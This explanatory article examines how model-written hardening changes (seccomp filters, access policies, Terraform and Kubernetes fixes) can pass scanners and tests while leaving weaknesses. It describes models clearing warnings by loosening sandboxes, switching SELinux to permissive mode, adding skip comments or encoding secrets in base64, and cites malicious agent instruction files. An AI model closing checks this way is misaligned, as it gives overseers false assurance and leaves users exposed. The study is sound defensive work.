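# Errors and false assurance in AI-generated hardening changes

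## What a hardening change does, and why a wrong one can go unnoticed

Security hardening means changing software, or the settings it runs under, so that an attacker can do less with it. Typical measures are switching off unused services, narrowing permissions, and checking input before a program acts on it. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind coding assistants, now write these changes, and automated tools often determine which ones a person sees. A change can pass the automated checks without reducing what an attacker can do.

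A hardening change is an edit meant to reduce what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone knows of a specific vulnerability. Definitions of hardening differ in breadth. OpenSSF's *Hardening* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers any process that reduces vulnerabilities or mitigates risk, and contrasts this with a narrower definition from the US standards institute NIST, under which the process must eliminate a means of attack. MITRE's *Harden*, part of a public catalogue of defensive techniques, defines the aim as raising the opportunity cost of breaking in.

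Users can see whether a feature such as an export button works. They usually can't see whether a hardening change works, because it prevents something most of them never attempt. Hardening is harder to distinguish from vulnerability patching, and both OpenSSF and MITRE count software updates as hardening. But a patch fixes one reported flaw, and the report often includes an exploit, a working attack that the developer can rerun after patching. Many hardening changes have no such attack to rerun.

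Four kinds of edit recur in this field. One is a sandbox policy, which limits what a running program can request from the operating system. On Linux, the usual mechanism is Seccomp, which filters system calls, the requests a program makes to open files, send data or start other programs. *Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) includes a policy of a few lines that denies every system call except `write`, which it permits only to standard output. Another kind of edit is a configuration setting, which can be a single line, such as one that turns on encryption for a storage bucket in Amazon's cloud. Such lines usually sit in infrastructure as code, which consists of files, such as Terraform files or Kubernetes manifests, that describe servers, networks and permissions. Tools then create these resources from the files.

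An input check rejects dangerous data. For example, the Java library plexus-utils, which unpacks archives, used to write an archive entry named `../escape.txt` into the folder above the one the user had chosen. The project fixed this by rejecting any entry whose full path does not begin with the path of the chosen folder. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses this fix as its opening example. A bounds annotation is a note in C code that tells the compiler how much memory a pointer may reach (say, `len` bytes from `buf`), and the compiler generates run-time checks from it. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's CodeMender agent has added these annotations to a widely used image library.

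Each of these edits has a security intent, which is the property that the rule or warning exists to protect. This is distinct from the text pattern a tool checks for. For the archive check, the intent is that no file is written outside the chosen folder, but a tool may check only for some comparison of paths before the write.

### From warning to merged change

The process starts with an instruction ("sandbox this service") or with a warning from a scanner, a tool that inspects code or configuration for known insecure patterns without running it. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes a system that sends the scanner's alert and data from the codebase to a language model, which proposes a fix. GitHub's *Assign code scanning alerts to Copilot for automated fixes in public preview* (2025) describes a feature that lets users select several alerts in a campaign and assign them all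 to Copilot's coding agent at once.

The model then edits the files, and acceptance checks run. An acceptance check is any automated test used to decide whether a change is good, such as a compiler, a test suite, a scanner, a known exploit, or a second model acting as judge. GitHub's agentic version re-runs the company's CodeQL scanner with the standard queries. According to GitHub's documentation, this cannot confirm a fix for an alert that came from a custom query or the extended security set.

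*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) describes the standard loop for infrastructure as code. The model writes Terraform, the command `terraform validate` checks the syntax, and a scanner named Checkov checks the security settings. If a check fails, a summary of the errors goes back to the model for another attempt, for up to five rounds in the paper's experiments. A later round can cause a security regression, which is a change that removes or weakens an existing protection.

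Once the checks pass, a person reviews the change. In Microsoft's version for Azure DevOps, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can review, edit and merge into the main code. The alert closes after the merge. Expert review is usually reliable, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), but it is labour-intensive and does not scale to modern backlogs. Knowing that the checks have passed also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than one would otherwise do.

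The evidence that showed the model what to fix is often reused to judge whether the fix worked, which weakens the whole process. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this oracle reuse, where an oracle is whatever determines the result of a test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies of how researchers validate patches, makes a similar distinction its main one, separating checks visible during the repair from evidence held back for the final assessment. In that literature, a patch that passes a given test suite is called "plausible". Calling it "correct" claims much more, because a finite suite samples only some of the program's behaviour.

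The test harness can also give misleading results. Wu and colleagues recount an older repair experiment on the PHP language in which the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests. A milder version of the problem arises when a broken build prevents an exploit from running and a poorly designed harness records the attack as blocked. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts (reproduced, blocked, inconclusive) and give no credit for inconclusive results.

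### Why the errors lean towards looseness

A rule that is too strict breaks something, and somebody complains. A rule that is too loose breaks nothing.

Alhindi and Hallett saw this happen when they asked seven developers with Seccomp experience to sandbox a 115-line C program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open and logs the result. One developer recorded the program's system calls with a tracing tool, pasted the trace into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first filter allowed everything by default, which the developer noticed and corrected. The program then ran for a few cycles and died when it tried to rename its log file, which it does once the file reaches a certain size. The trace had ended before that point, so the filter did not allow `rename`. After a hint from the researchers, the developer found the missing call immediately.

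That sandbox, and another that a second participant wrote by hand from a full trace, also allowed 15 calls that the program did not need, including one that starts other programs. Access that a policy grants but the program does not need is called over-permission. Allowing the extra calls caused no crash, and they stayed in the policy.

An overly strict change can also go unnoticed for a while. Two of the seven left out the call that the program needs to exit after an error, and a fault like that stays invisible until an error occurs. It then causes a failure that someone can trace, whereas nothing comparable reveals excess access short of an attack. *Multiview*, a study by Shen, Shan and Zhou of how administrators fix wrongly denied access, makes the same point about users, who report denials but rarely notice or complain about permissions they should not have.

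People also make insecure changes without help from a model. Shen and colleagues cite *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), which found that 38.1% of real access-denied cases ended with a new security misconfiguration. In Shen and colleagues' own trial, 20 participants worked on five real problems, and 44.0% of the fixes they made without the team's diagnostic tool were insecure. The team also describes an access problem on an Apache web server for which the most upvoted forum answer was to disable access control completely.

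An automated repair loop has the same bias. Each denial message identifies a permission to add, but no message identifies one to remove, so a model that keeps editing until nothing fails is corrected only toward granting more access. A scanner partly offsets this by reporting settings that are too open, but only those that someone has written a rule for. Replaying an exploit can also show that a setting is too open, but only for that one attack.

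The remedy is to test that forbidden actions are blocked. Three developers in the Seccomp study had their sandboxed program attempt a forbidden action to confirm that the kernel would stop it. In one case the action succeeded because the developer had written the filter but forgotten to call it. Until that test, the program had run normally without a sandbox.

### The false-assurance rate

False assurance is confidence in a protection that is absent, incomplete or not enforced. Counting it requires recording separately whether each change passed its acceptance check and whether it provides the intended protection. The table shows each combination of these results, using invented figures for 200 changes.

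| | Protection delivered | Protection not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passed** | *a* = 120, sound change | *b* = 30, false assurance |
| **Check failed** | *c* = 10, protective but rejected | *d* = 40, faulty and rejected |

The false-assurance rate is the share of passing changes that do not deliver the intended protection:

false-assurance rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With the invented figures, the false-assurance rate is 30 / 150, or 20%. The denominator leaves out rejected changes because nobody relies on them. Suppose the 50 rejected edits go back to the model and all pass on the second attempt, 20 with the protection in place and 30 without. The pass rate rises from 75% to 100%, and the number of sound changes from 120 to 140. The false-assurance rate also rises, to 60 / 200, or 30%, but a team that tracked only passes would not see this.

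Real data in this form exist for vulnerability patches. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini Flash model write 319 patches for 64 known Java vulnerabilities. Of these, 79 were secure and passed the functional tests, 33 passed the tests but remained exploitable, one was secure but failed the tests, 164 were insecure and failed the tests, and 42 did not compile. The paper reports the 33 as 10.3% of all patches. If the functional tests are the acceptance check, however, 33 of the 112 accepted patches were exploitable, a false-assurance rate of 29%. This is the relevant rate for someone who sees only the accepted patches.

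Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call the same cell of the table a "fake fix". They expect people with a model's help to produce more of them, but their pilot, with eight doctoral students and the older model GPT-4o mini, found the opposite. Participants working alone made two fake fixes in 16 submissions, and participants with the model made none in 16. These numbers are far too small to settle anything, but they show why a rate for models needs a rate for people to compare it with.

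The hard part of the formula is *b*, because nobody observes "protection delivered" directly. Estimating it requires evidence that played no part in making the change, and the result depends on how thoroughly someone looks for that evidence. Iranmanesh and colleagues had a second agent attack each patch once it had blocked the exploit used to build it. In 41 of 101 runs, the agent found another way to get past the patch. They treat 41% as an upper bound on truly distinct attacks, since some may be the same attack in another encoding. But a longer search might have found more.

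### When a wrong change is worse than none

A missing protection is a known problem while its warning is open. A failed hardening change closes the ticket and removes the warning, so the next person has less reason to look carefully. It may also justify dropping another defence, since running a service under a privileged account can seem acceptable if the service is "sandboxed". This is an inference about how teams reason, not a finding from these studies. Some changes also do direct damage. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 53.9% of 6,080 patches left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both.

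The plexus-utils check shows how long an unnoticed error can last. It tested whether an entry's resolved path began with the same characters as the chosen folder's path, so when that folder was named `target`, it accepted an entry that resolved to a neighbouring folder named `target_EVIL`. The project closed that gap more than nine years after the first fix. The first fix still made users safer, because it stopped the attack in the original report and its deeper variants.

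Partial protection is often worth having. In the *P2Patch* study, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired the vulnerabilities in a single pass, without seeing an exploit. On average, its patches blocked 78.1% of the attack paths that the researchers had held back and that the official fixes close. *CodeMechanic* (2026) presents a repair tool that produced 51 patches that passed exploit replay. A manual audit found that 34 were acceptable mitigations, 17 of which matched the developer's full repair. The remaining 17 of the 51 broke intended functions. A wrong change can also be harmless, as when it clears a warning about code that no attacker can reach.

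The number of permissions a hardening change leaves in place matters less than what an attacker could do with them and whether anyone has overestimated the protection. Docker's default Seccomp profile for containers disables only around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective", which is a fair label for a policy that has to suit almost every application. The two over-permissive sandboxes in the Seccomp study allowed only 26 and 27 calls, but Alhindi and Hallett still judged them somewhat ineffective because an attacker who took over the program could start new processes, read and write files, and use the network.

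Most of the available measurements concern patches for known vulnerabilities or repairs to configuration files; far fewer cover sandbox policies or bounds annotations. The models tested are often one or more generations old. Agyekum and Santos tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both available in December 2024, and Al-Maamari identifies the Gemini model as version 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in another. The 1Password figures, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are among the more recent. It is also unclear whether the patch results make AI-generated hardening in general look more or less reliable than it is. A patch can usually be tested against an exploit, which should expose some bad edits that would go unnoticed in other hardening changes, but repairing a subtle flaw across several files is harder than turning on encryption.

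## Sandbox and access policies that allow too much

A seccomp filter is a small program that the Linux kernel runs each time a sandboxed process makes a system call. It receives the call's number and raw argument values, and returns an action, such as allowing the call, refusing it with an error, or killing the process. In an allow-list, the default action is to refuse or kill, and the author lists the exceptions.

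*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) describes two properties that affect what a filter can prevent. A file path reaches the kernel as a pointer to text in the program's memory, and the filter cannot follow pointers, so it can block opening all files but can't allow one file and forbid another. Child processes also inherit the filter, so any program started from inside the sandbox runs under the same list of calls.

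Access-control policies work at a higher level, on requests such as a patient asking to read a medical record. Open Policy Agent is an engine for such decisions, and Rego is the language of its rules. The application describes each request as structured data, the engine evaluates the rules against it, and the application acts on the result. A policy that lets patients read their own records might look like this:

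```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "patient"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "record"
    input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

A rule applies only if every line inside the braces is true. If a policy has several `allow` rules, only one has to apply for access to be granted. Deleting the last condition lets any patient read any record, yet the file still compiles. The `default` line sets the result when no rule applies. Without it, the result is "undefined", and the application's code has to interpret it.

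### What the model works from

A model can draft a policy from a written description, a record of past activity, or the denials that a stricter policy produced.

Application descriptions are often incomplete. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bookstore application whose README says publishers can view their own books but doesn't define "own". A second file gives each book an owner, and a third sets that owner to the publisher's username. A model that reads only the README has to guess what "own" means, and a rule letting publishers view any book would look plausible.

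Records of past access have gaps as well. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) includes a prompt for generating the smallest set of rules that covers every recorded permission. The model merges similar rules by dropping the attribute on which they differ, and it must discard any merged rule that covers a recorded denial. This check misses access that should be denied but has no recorded denial. If nurses on wards A and B have read a set of charts and nobody on ward C has tried, a rule that lets all nurses read them passes the check.

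A system-call trace also contains calls that the program no longer needs by the time a filter takes effect. In Alhindi and Hallett's usability trial, one participant had ChatGPT write a seccomp filter from a trace. Such a trace begins with the call that starts the program, followed by the calls that load its libraries. The participant's filter took effect just before the main loop, when the program had finished with all of these calls. ChatGPT allowed them anyway, including the one that executes programs, and the participant trusted the result.

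The 15 surplus calls made up 58% of that filter. This result comes from one participant, and the paper does not give the ChatGPT version. The mistake was to treat every call in the trace as required, and the participant who copied the trace by hand made it too. Three others matched each traced call to the program's code before allowing it. One of them compiled the program so that it loaded no separate libraries, which kept most of the start-up calls out of the trace. The ChatGPT user had expected to save time but took longer than anyone else who finished.

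### A file converter after four rounds of loosening

Drafting a policy from access denials is the most direct way to make it too permissive, because each denial prompts the model to add a permission. An invented, slightly simplified example shows how these permissions accumulate.

A small service converts PNG images to JPEG. Once it has loaded its libraries and installed its filter, it needs ten system calls: `openat`, `newfstatat`, `read`, `lseek`, `write` and `close` for files, `brk`, `mmap` and `munmap` for memory, and `exit_group` to finish. A model writes a filter that allows these ten and kills the process on any other call. It then runs the converter's test suite and adds the calls the kernel refused to the filter's allowed list, until every test passes.

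| Round | What the converter was doing when the kernel stopped it | Calls added | Calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10 |
| 1 | Checking whether its output goes to a terminal, for a progress bar | `ioctl` | 11 |
| 2 | Asking a local system service for the user's name, to put in the image's metadata | `socket`, `connect` | 13 |
| 3 | Starting a shell to run the `file` utility, because a test image has no file extension | `pipe2`, `clone`, `dup2`, `execve`, `wait4` | 18 |
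| 4 | Waiting for the shell and the utility, which inherited the filter and died at start-up | 12 more, among them `access`, `mprotect` and `rt_sigaction` | 30 |

The over-permission is the share of granted calls that the program does not need:

over-permission = (granted − needed) / granted = (30 − 10) / 30 = 67%

Each addition was a response to a real error message, but none was necessary for converting a PNG. In the first two rounds, if the filter had returned an error instead of killing the converter, the converter would have kept running without its progress bar or the user's name. The shell runs only for files of unknown type, which the deployed service never receives.

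The fraction counts every call equally. `execve`, which runs another program, is only one of the 30, but it changes what an attacker can do far more than `ioctl` does. If a malformed image lets an attacker take over the converter, the original ten calls already let them read and overwrite any file the service's account can reach, because the filter can't check paths. But they have to do everything inside the converter's own process, through injected code.

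With `execve` the attacker can start a shell and use the tools already on the machine. The inherited filter would normally prevent this, because most programs die at start-up when they have only ten calls, but the fourth round allowed the calls a shell needs. The attacker can also send files out over the network with `socket` and `connect`, which were added so that the program could look up a username. Seccomp can check numeric arguments, so a narrower fix could have limited `socket` to local connections.

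Removing `execve` would lower the over-permission from 67% to 66%. A useful measure therefore has to record which permissions are surplus as well as how many.

### Wildcards

Cloud permissions have the same problem on a larger scale, because one character can grant hundreds of them. In Amazon Web Services (AWS) policies, `*` allows every action on every service, and `s3:*` allows every action on the S3 storage service. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) counts 106 S3 actions, of which most applications use only a few.

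Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the permissions declared in 789 open-source AWS applications with those the code appears to use. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and required 1.55. Only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions, so a minority with very broad grants accounts for most of the excess. Applications with wildcards had an average over-permission ratio 274 times that of applications without them. In 18.8% of applications, the excess included permissions that let an attacker gain further privileges.

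The study examined policies that developers published and did not set out to measure what models write, but it does provide a human baseline. That baseline is poor enough that a model would improve many of these applications by replacing `*` with a dozen named permissions, even if half of them were unnecessary.

Models also misplace wildcards. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a request for read access to project files, where a model might allow `project-*` instead of the intended `project-data/*`. The first pattern also matches anything else whose name begins with "project-". In its second example, a request mentions the storage buckets for logs and backups, and the policy opens every bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name.

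### Conditions, people and denials that go missing

When a policy written from a plain-language description allows too much, the cause is often that the code omits a few words of the description. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) identifies four such failures in model-written Rego, none of which causes a compiler error.

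The model may drop a condition, such as "for their team" or "when assigned", and write a rule broader than the original sentence. It may also replace a person with a role, so a permission for "the assigned nurse" becomes a check that the user is a nurse, which every nurse passes. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case in Cedar, another policy language. A musician wants to let her band download her new album. If the policy identifies band members by the text label "band member", a member of any band can download it. The correct rule looks up the album's band and checks whether the user is on that band's list of members.

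A third failure is leaving out explicit denials. When asked to express "nurses may not change prescriptions", a model often writes `default allow := false` with no active `deny` rule. On its own, that file refuses every request, including the nurse's, so Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy slightly overstate the problem when they write that such a policy enforces nothing. But if someone later adds a rule that lets clinical staff edit prescriptions, nurses can edit them too, because no rule excludes them. Adding a `deny` rule isn't always enough either. Rego doesn't treat the name `deny` specially, so either the `allow` rule must depend on it or the application must check it separately. In Cedar, by contrast, a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`.

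The last failure is a missing `default` line, which leaves unmatched requests undefined. Whether that grants access depends on the application.

To measure these failures, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy took 372 access-control statements from an existing dataset, each naming a subject, an action and a resource. The baseline gave each statement to a Claude model (version not stated) with one fixed prompt asking for Rego that denies access by default. In the structured method, the same model first split the statement into parts such as subject, action and condition, and software checked these parts against a list of permitted values. The model then wrote the Rego and had up to three rounds to correct errors reported by a compiler and a style checker. Two further checks searched the original statement for words indicating ownership ("their own records") or status ("pending") and reported an error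 if the Rego had no matching condition.

The single prompt yielded executable Rego for only 77 of the 372 statements. The security comparison covers those 77:

| Property | Single prompt | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| Active deny rule, where the statement forbids something | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership condition, where the statement has one | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status condition, where the statement has one | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
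| Refusal by default | 77 of 77 | 75 of 77 |

The baseline omitted the ownership condition in three of the five policies that needed one (60%) and the status condition in four of nine (44%), while the structured method omitted neither. The structured method searches for the same conditions that the measure counts, so its score of zero shows that the search works on these sentences. The score is little evidence of how the method handles conditions that nobody wrote a search for, such as "during business hours". The results include no rate for roles that replace individuals. The baseline never omitted the default, but its prompt had asked for one.

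The study's own tests would have missed some of these faults. The study gave each policy a negative test, a request that the policy should refuse. Of the baseline policies, 96.1% passed and three failed, although at least five had a known defect. A negative test can miss a defect because its request needs to violate only one of the policy's conditions. If the request comes from a user with the wrong role, a policy that lacks its ownership condition still refuses it and passes the test. Only a request that is correct in every respect except ownership would expose the missing condition.

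### How often model-written policies are wrong

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how much more access model-written seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux policies grant than programs need. The only evidence for those mechanisms is the single participant described above. Researchers have studied cloud and application policies more, but mostly with measures that also count excessive strictness as an error.

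A fluent explanation of an access policy is weak evidence that a model has interpreted the policy correctly. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had models explain 587 real AWS policies in plain language and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. An automated solver checked whether the two versions allowed the same requests. The versions matched for 93.7% of the policies with the best model, Grok 3, and for 15.4% to 45.8% with models without extended reasoning. A Claude model explained policies consistently but often rebuilt them wrongly. When asked to predict whether a policy would allow particular requests, the reasoning models were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time.

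Vatsa and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, on 200 Cedar cases with a known correct policy. Asked directly, it wrote an equivalent policy in 132 cases, or 66%. At most 34% of its policies allowed too much, because some of the incorrect ones may have been too strict instead. The errors were worse when the model also had to define the policy's vocabulary. Given requirements for a medical-records system, it defined resources and actions so broadly that distinctions between them disappeared, and it decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly.

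Their own system, AutoCedar, raised the 132 to 178 by telling the model both when a policy allows too much and when it allows too little. The model first proposes a formal version of each requirement, along with the policy's vocabulary if the application has none. A person or a reviewing model approves these, and the system uses them to calculate "floors", requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", limits that it must not exceed. The model then writes the policy. If the policy exceeds a ceiling, the model receives an instruction to tighten it and a specific request that it wrongly allows, feedback that an ordinary loop does not give. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted a rule against downloading embargoed tracks in the album example, the checker returned a case in which the producer downloads one.

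The ceilings are only as good as that review. If the reviewer accepts "band member" as a text label, no later check can notice.

Real applications rarely come with a correct policy for comparison. For 228 GitHub repositories, Mostofa and colleagues had one set of models write policies and another write test requests with expected answers, both from the same code and documentation. After repair, 99% to 100% of the policies passed their language's validator, but agreement with the expected answers was much lower for some languages. Rego policies agreed on 76.3% to 80.2% of requests, compared with 98.2% to 99.6% for OpenFGA, a language based on relations between users and objects. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the tests, since a manual review found that 3% to 8% of sampled tests were wrong. Agreement could also overstate correctness, because both sets of models worked from the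 same evidence and could have misread it in the same way. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the policies developers had already written for these repositories failed validation.

### Policies that only write to a log

A policy can have the right rules and still block nothing. SELinux and AppArmor confine Linux programs using rules that an administrator loads. Both have a mode, called permissive in SELinux and complain in AppArmor, in which the kernel logs each action that breaks the rules but still allows it. Seccomp has a similar action that logs a system call and allows it.

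Permissive modes exist for testing new policies, but they are also a quick way to stop errors. A model told to fix a service that SELinux keeps blocking can switch the system to permissive mode with one command, and the service will work. The over-permission fraction stays the same because it is calculated from the rules, but the program can now do anything its account allows.

The switch is easy to miss because SELinux can exempt a single type of process while still reporting that the system as a whole is enforcing. Its log entries for exempted actions still contain the word "denied", followed by a field, `permissive=1`, that shows the action succeeded. A person or model searching the log for denials could therefore mistake these actions for blocked ones. Reading the policy doesn't help much either, because even SELinux's simplified default policy has nearly 40,000 lines of rules, according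 to *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026). The dependable check is to attempt a forbidden action and see whether it fails, as some participants in the seccomp trial did.

No study seems to have counted how often models leave a policy in logging mode. This would be easy to measure, since an acceptance check can read the mode directly.

### Removing one permission at a time

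Denials can only lead to added permissions, so removing unneeded ones requires another method, such as permission-minimality testing. The tester runs a task with all its permissions, removes one, restores the starting conditions and runs the task again. If the task succeeds both times, it did not need that permission. Testing each of *n* permissions this way takes *n* + 1 runs, so the loosened converter would need 31.

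*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. An attacker can hide requests in these files. In the paper's running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the file tells the agent to upload an archive first. A model translates the upload into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer tool and connect to the outside host. The agent can rename the function without the connection, so the test marks that permission as unnecessary and flags the file.

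The test flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at about 22 cents per file. Every run used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. The attacks were also unrelated to the task, which makes them easier to distinguish from it than a sandbox's leftover permissions, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to policies like the converter's.

Removing a permission can show whether a task needs it only if the removal also takes away some access. If a policy allows reading both a folder and a file inside it, deleting the file permission changes nothing, so the task's success afterward doesn't show that the agent can do without the file. Shi and colleagues therefore compare the access before and after each removal. They also warn against removing every flagged permission at once, because an agent with two editing tools can do without either one but perhaps not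 without both.

A failed run doesn't prove that a permission is necessary, because the agent may have failed for some other reason. In a seccomp filter, the choice of action can cause the failure. If the filter blocks `ioctl` by returning an error instead of killing the converter, the converter continues.

More seriously, the test covers only what the task does. A ten-second test in the seccomp trial would end before the program first renamed its log, so `rename` would look unnecessary. Calls used to handle errors, run monthly jobs or restore backups can look unnecessary for the same reason. Running a longer, more varied task and reading the code for untested paths both reduce the risk.

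### Starting loose and tightening later

The best argument for starting with a loose policy is that nobody knows all the rare paths of a large program in advance. A filter that kills a payment service at the end of the month may do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop, and the team may then remove it. Some looseness is deliberate. One participant in the seccomp trial allowed several variants of the same calls so that the sandbox would work on other processors and library versions, and others avoided argument checks that a later change to the program might break. Logging mode works well with a loose starting policy because it records what the program needs without interrupting it.

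This approach works only if someone later tightens the policy. A loose policy raises no errors to prompt that work, so something else has to, such as a named owner and a date when enforcement begins. The period before that date has to be long enough to include jobs that rarely run. Someone then has to use the log to remove permissions, which is a different task from adding the ones listed there as missing.

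*Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends regular use of AWS's Access Analyzer, which shows when each policy was last used and can generate a narrower one from a user's recent activity. The paper warns that the generated policy may be too strict, for the same reason as a policy built from a short trace. Reviewers also need to see what the narrower policy changes before they approve it. In a user study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of checking policy changes rose from 39% to 93% when they used a tool that described, in readable patterns, which requests a policy allows.

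An access policy that has been tightened once can become too permissive again. AWS publishes ready-made policies that customers attach to their own accounts and that Amazon can change. In December 2021, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount, Amazon mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a policy that was supposed to give its support staff access only to metadata. Providers also split broad permissions into finer ones over time, so a policy that was as narrow as possible when it was written then grants more than it has to.

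## Configuration fixes that clear the scanner's warning but leave the weakness

Testing permissions one at a time is slow and covers only permissions. A scanner can check hundreds of other settings in seconds. Checkov, the scanner in Agyekum and Santos's repair loop, needs no cloud account and covers Kubernetes files as well as Terraform. But each of its rules checks text in the file, and a model can change that text without removing the weakness behind the warning.

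### How a scanner tests a file

Checkov parses a file into resources, such as a storage bucket or a container, and their attributes. It then runs the rules that apply to each type of resource. *LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025) includes the code of one rule, CKV_K8S_20, which applies to Kubernetes containers. A container passes if its security settings include `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` and fails if the attribute is missing or has another value.

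According to Prowler's *Containers run with AllowPrivilegeEscalation*, the setting is meant to stop a child process from gaining more privileges than its parent. Ye and colleagues point out that `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a Linux capability that carries many of an administrator's powers, overrides the setting, so a proper fix must also remove that capability. The rule's code doesn't check capabilities, so a container with both the correct setting and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` passes.

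Other scanners use different criteria. KubeLinter has a rule for the same weakness, and DeepSource's *Container allows privilege escalation* recommends fixing it by setting both `allowPrivilegeEscalation` and `privileged` to false and removing `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

A rule can also make a setting look more important than it is. christophetd's *Stop worrying about ‘allowPrivilegeEscalation’* advises readers to turn the option off where that is easy, but not to expect that leaving it on will by itself get anyone hacked.

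Some mismatch between a rule's intent and its test is unavoidable, because the intent concerns what a running system allows and the scanner reads only the file. A value in that file may depend on a variable, another module or a cloud provider's default. Some Checkov rules, with IDs that begin `CKV2`, reduce the mismatch by testing connections between resources, but they cover only the connections written into the rules.

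### An edit that satisfies the rule

One of these connection rules, Checkov's CKV2_AWS_11, covers virtual private clouds (VPCs), which are private networks inside AWS. Checkov's policy index lists it as "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs". A flow log records the traffic that enters and leaves a VPC. The matching documentation, Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, recommends logging rejected packets in particular, because they help reveal unusual traffic. But the only configuration argument it lists for the fix is `vpc_id`, which connects the log to the network.

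Suppose a model receives this file and the warning:

```
resource "aws_vpc" "main" {
  cidr_block = "10.0.0.0/16"
}
```

It leaves the network as it is and adds a flow log, using a role and a log group that another file defines:

```
resource "aws_flow_log" "main" {
  vpc_id          = aws_vpc.main.id
  traffic_type    = "ACCEPT"
  iam_role_arn    = aws_iam_role.logs.arn
  log_destination = aws_cloudwatch_log_group.vpc.arn
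}
```

This invented edit meets the documented requirement because the network now has a flow log, but `"ACCEPT"` limits the log to traffic that the network let through. If an attacker probes the network for open ports and the firewall rules reject the attempts, the log won't record them. The documentation's example uses `"ALL"`, which records both accepted and rejected traffic. The edit is still an improvement, since a record of accepted traffic is useful in an investigation. But it omits part of the protection that the documentation recommends, and the scanner no longer gives the warning that might have led someone to notice.

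### Four routes to a clean result

A model can move a dangerous setting to a place the scanner's rule doesn't check. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a scanner flags a container for `privileged: true`, and the repair deletes that line but adds the `SYS_ADMIN` capability. The rule now passes, but the container keeps much of the power that made the original setting dangerous.

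Changing how a value is written can also clear the warning without fixing the weakness. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) shows a password stored as plain text in a Kubernetes file and recommends either encoding it in base64 or moving it to a dedicated secrets manager. Only the secrets manager protects the password. Base64 can be decoded without a key, so anyone who can read the file can recover the password with one command.

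*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a Terraform file that launches servers with unencrypted disks. Asked to fix this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the wrong attribute, changing `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false. Taking a server off the public internet looks like a security improvement, and often is one, but the disks remained unencrypted. The correct fix was to add `encrypted = true` to the disk's settings.

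This edit could mislead someone who reads the change without rescanning the file, but Checkov still reported the encryption warning. When Chauhan's system returned that result to the model, the second attempt was correct.

**Adding a skip comment.** Most scanners let developers suppress a warning. Checkov's documentation shows a storage bucket that anyone can read, with this comment inside its definition:

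```
#checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_20:The bucket is a public static content host
```

A Checkov skip comment leaves the bucket public and changes the result for that rule from failed to skipped. This is the right outcome for a bucket that hosts a public website, but the same comment would also work on a bucket of customer records. Checkov does not check whether the stated reason is valid, and one Kubernetes example in its documentation gives the reason as "I don't care about Privilege Escalation".

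Suppressions can satisfy a merge requirement. Sourcegraph's *Checkov Terraform vulnerability scanning*, written for its engineers, says Checkov failures should usually block a merge until they are "either resolved or skipped". It allows skips for false positives and for problems that would take too long to fix. Palo Alto Networks' *developer suppressions* says that once a suppression reaches the default branch, later pull requests and periodic scans stop flagging the issue.

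An automated judge can make the same mistake. Chauhan's system treats a warning as resolved when the rule's ID is missing from Checkov's list of failures. Checkov lists suppressed rules as skipped, not failed, so a repair that only added a skip comment would apparently count as verified. None of the four repair studies discussed in this section reports how often models add suppressions. An acceptance check could compare the skip comments before and after the edit, or delete any new ones before the rescan. It would also need to protect the scanner's settings, because a rule switched off on Checkov's command line does not appear in the results at all.

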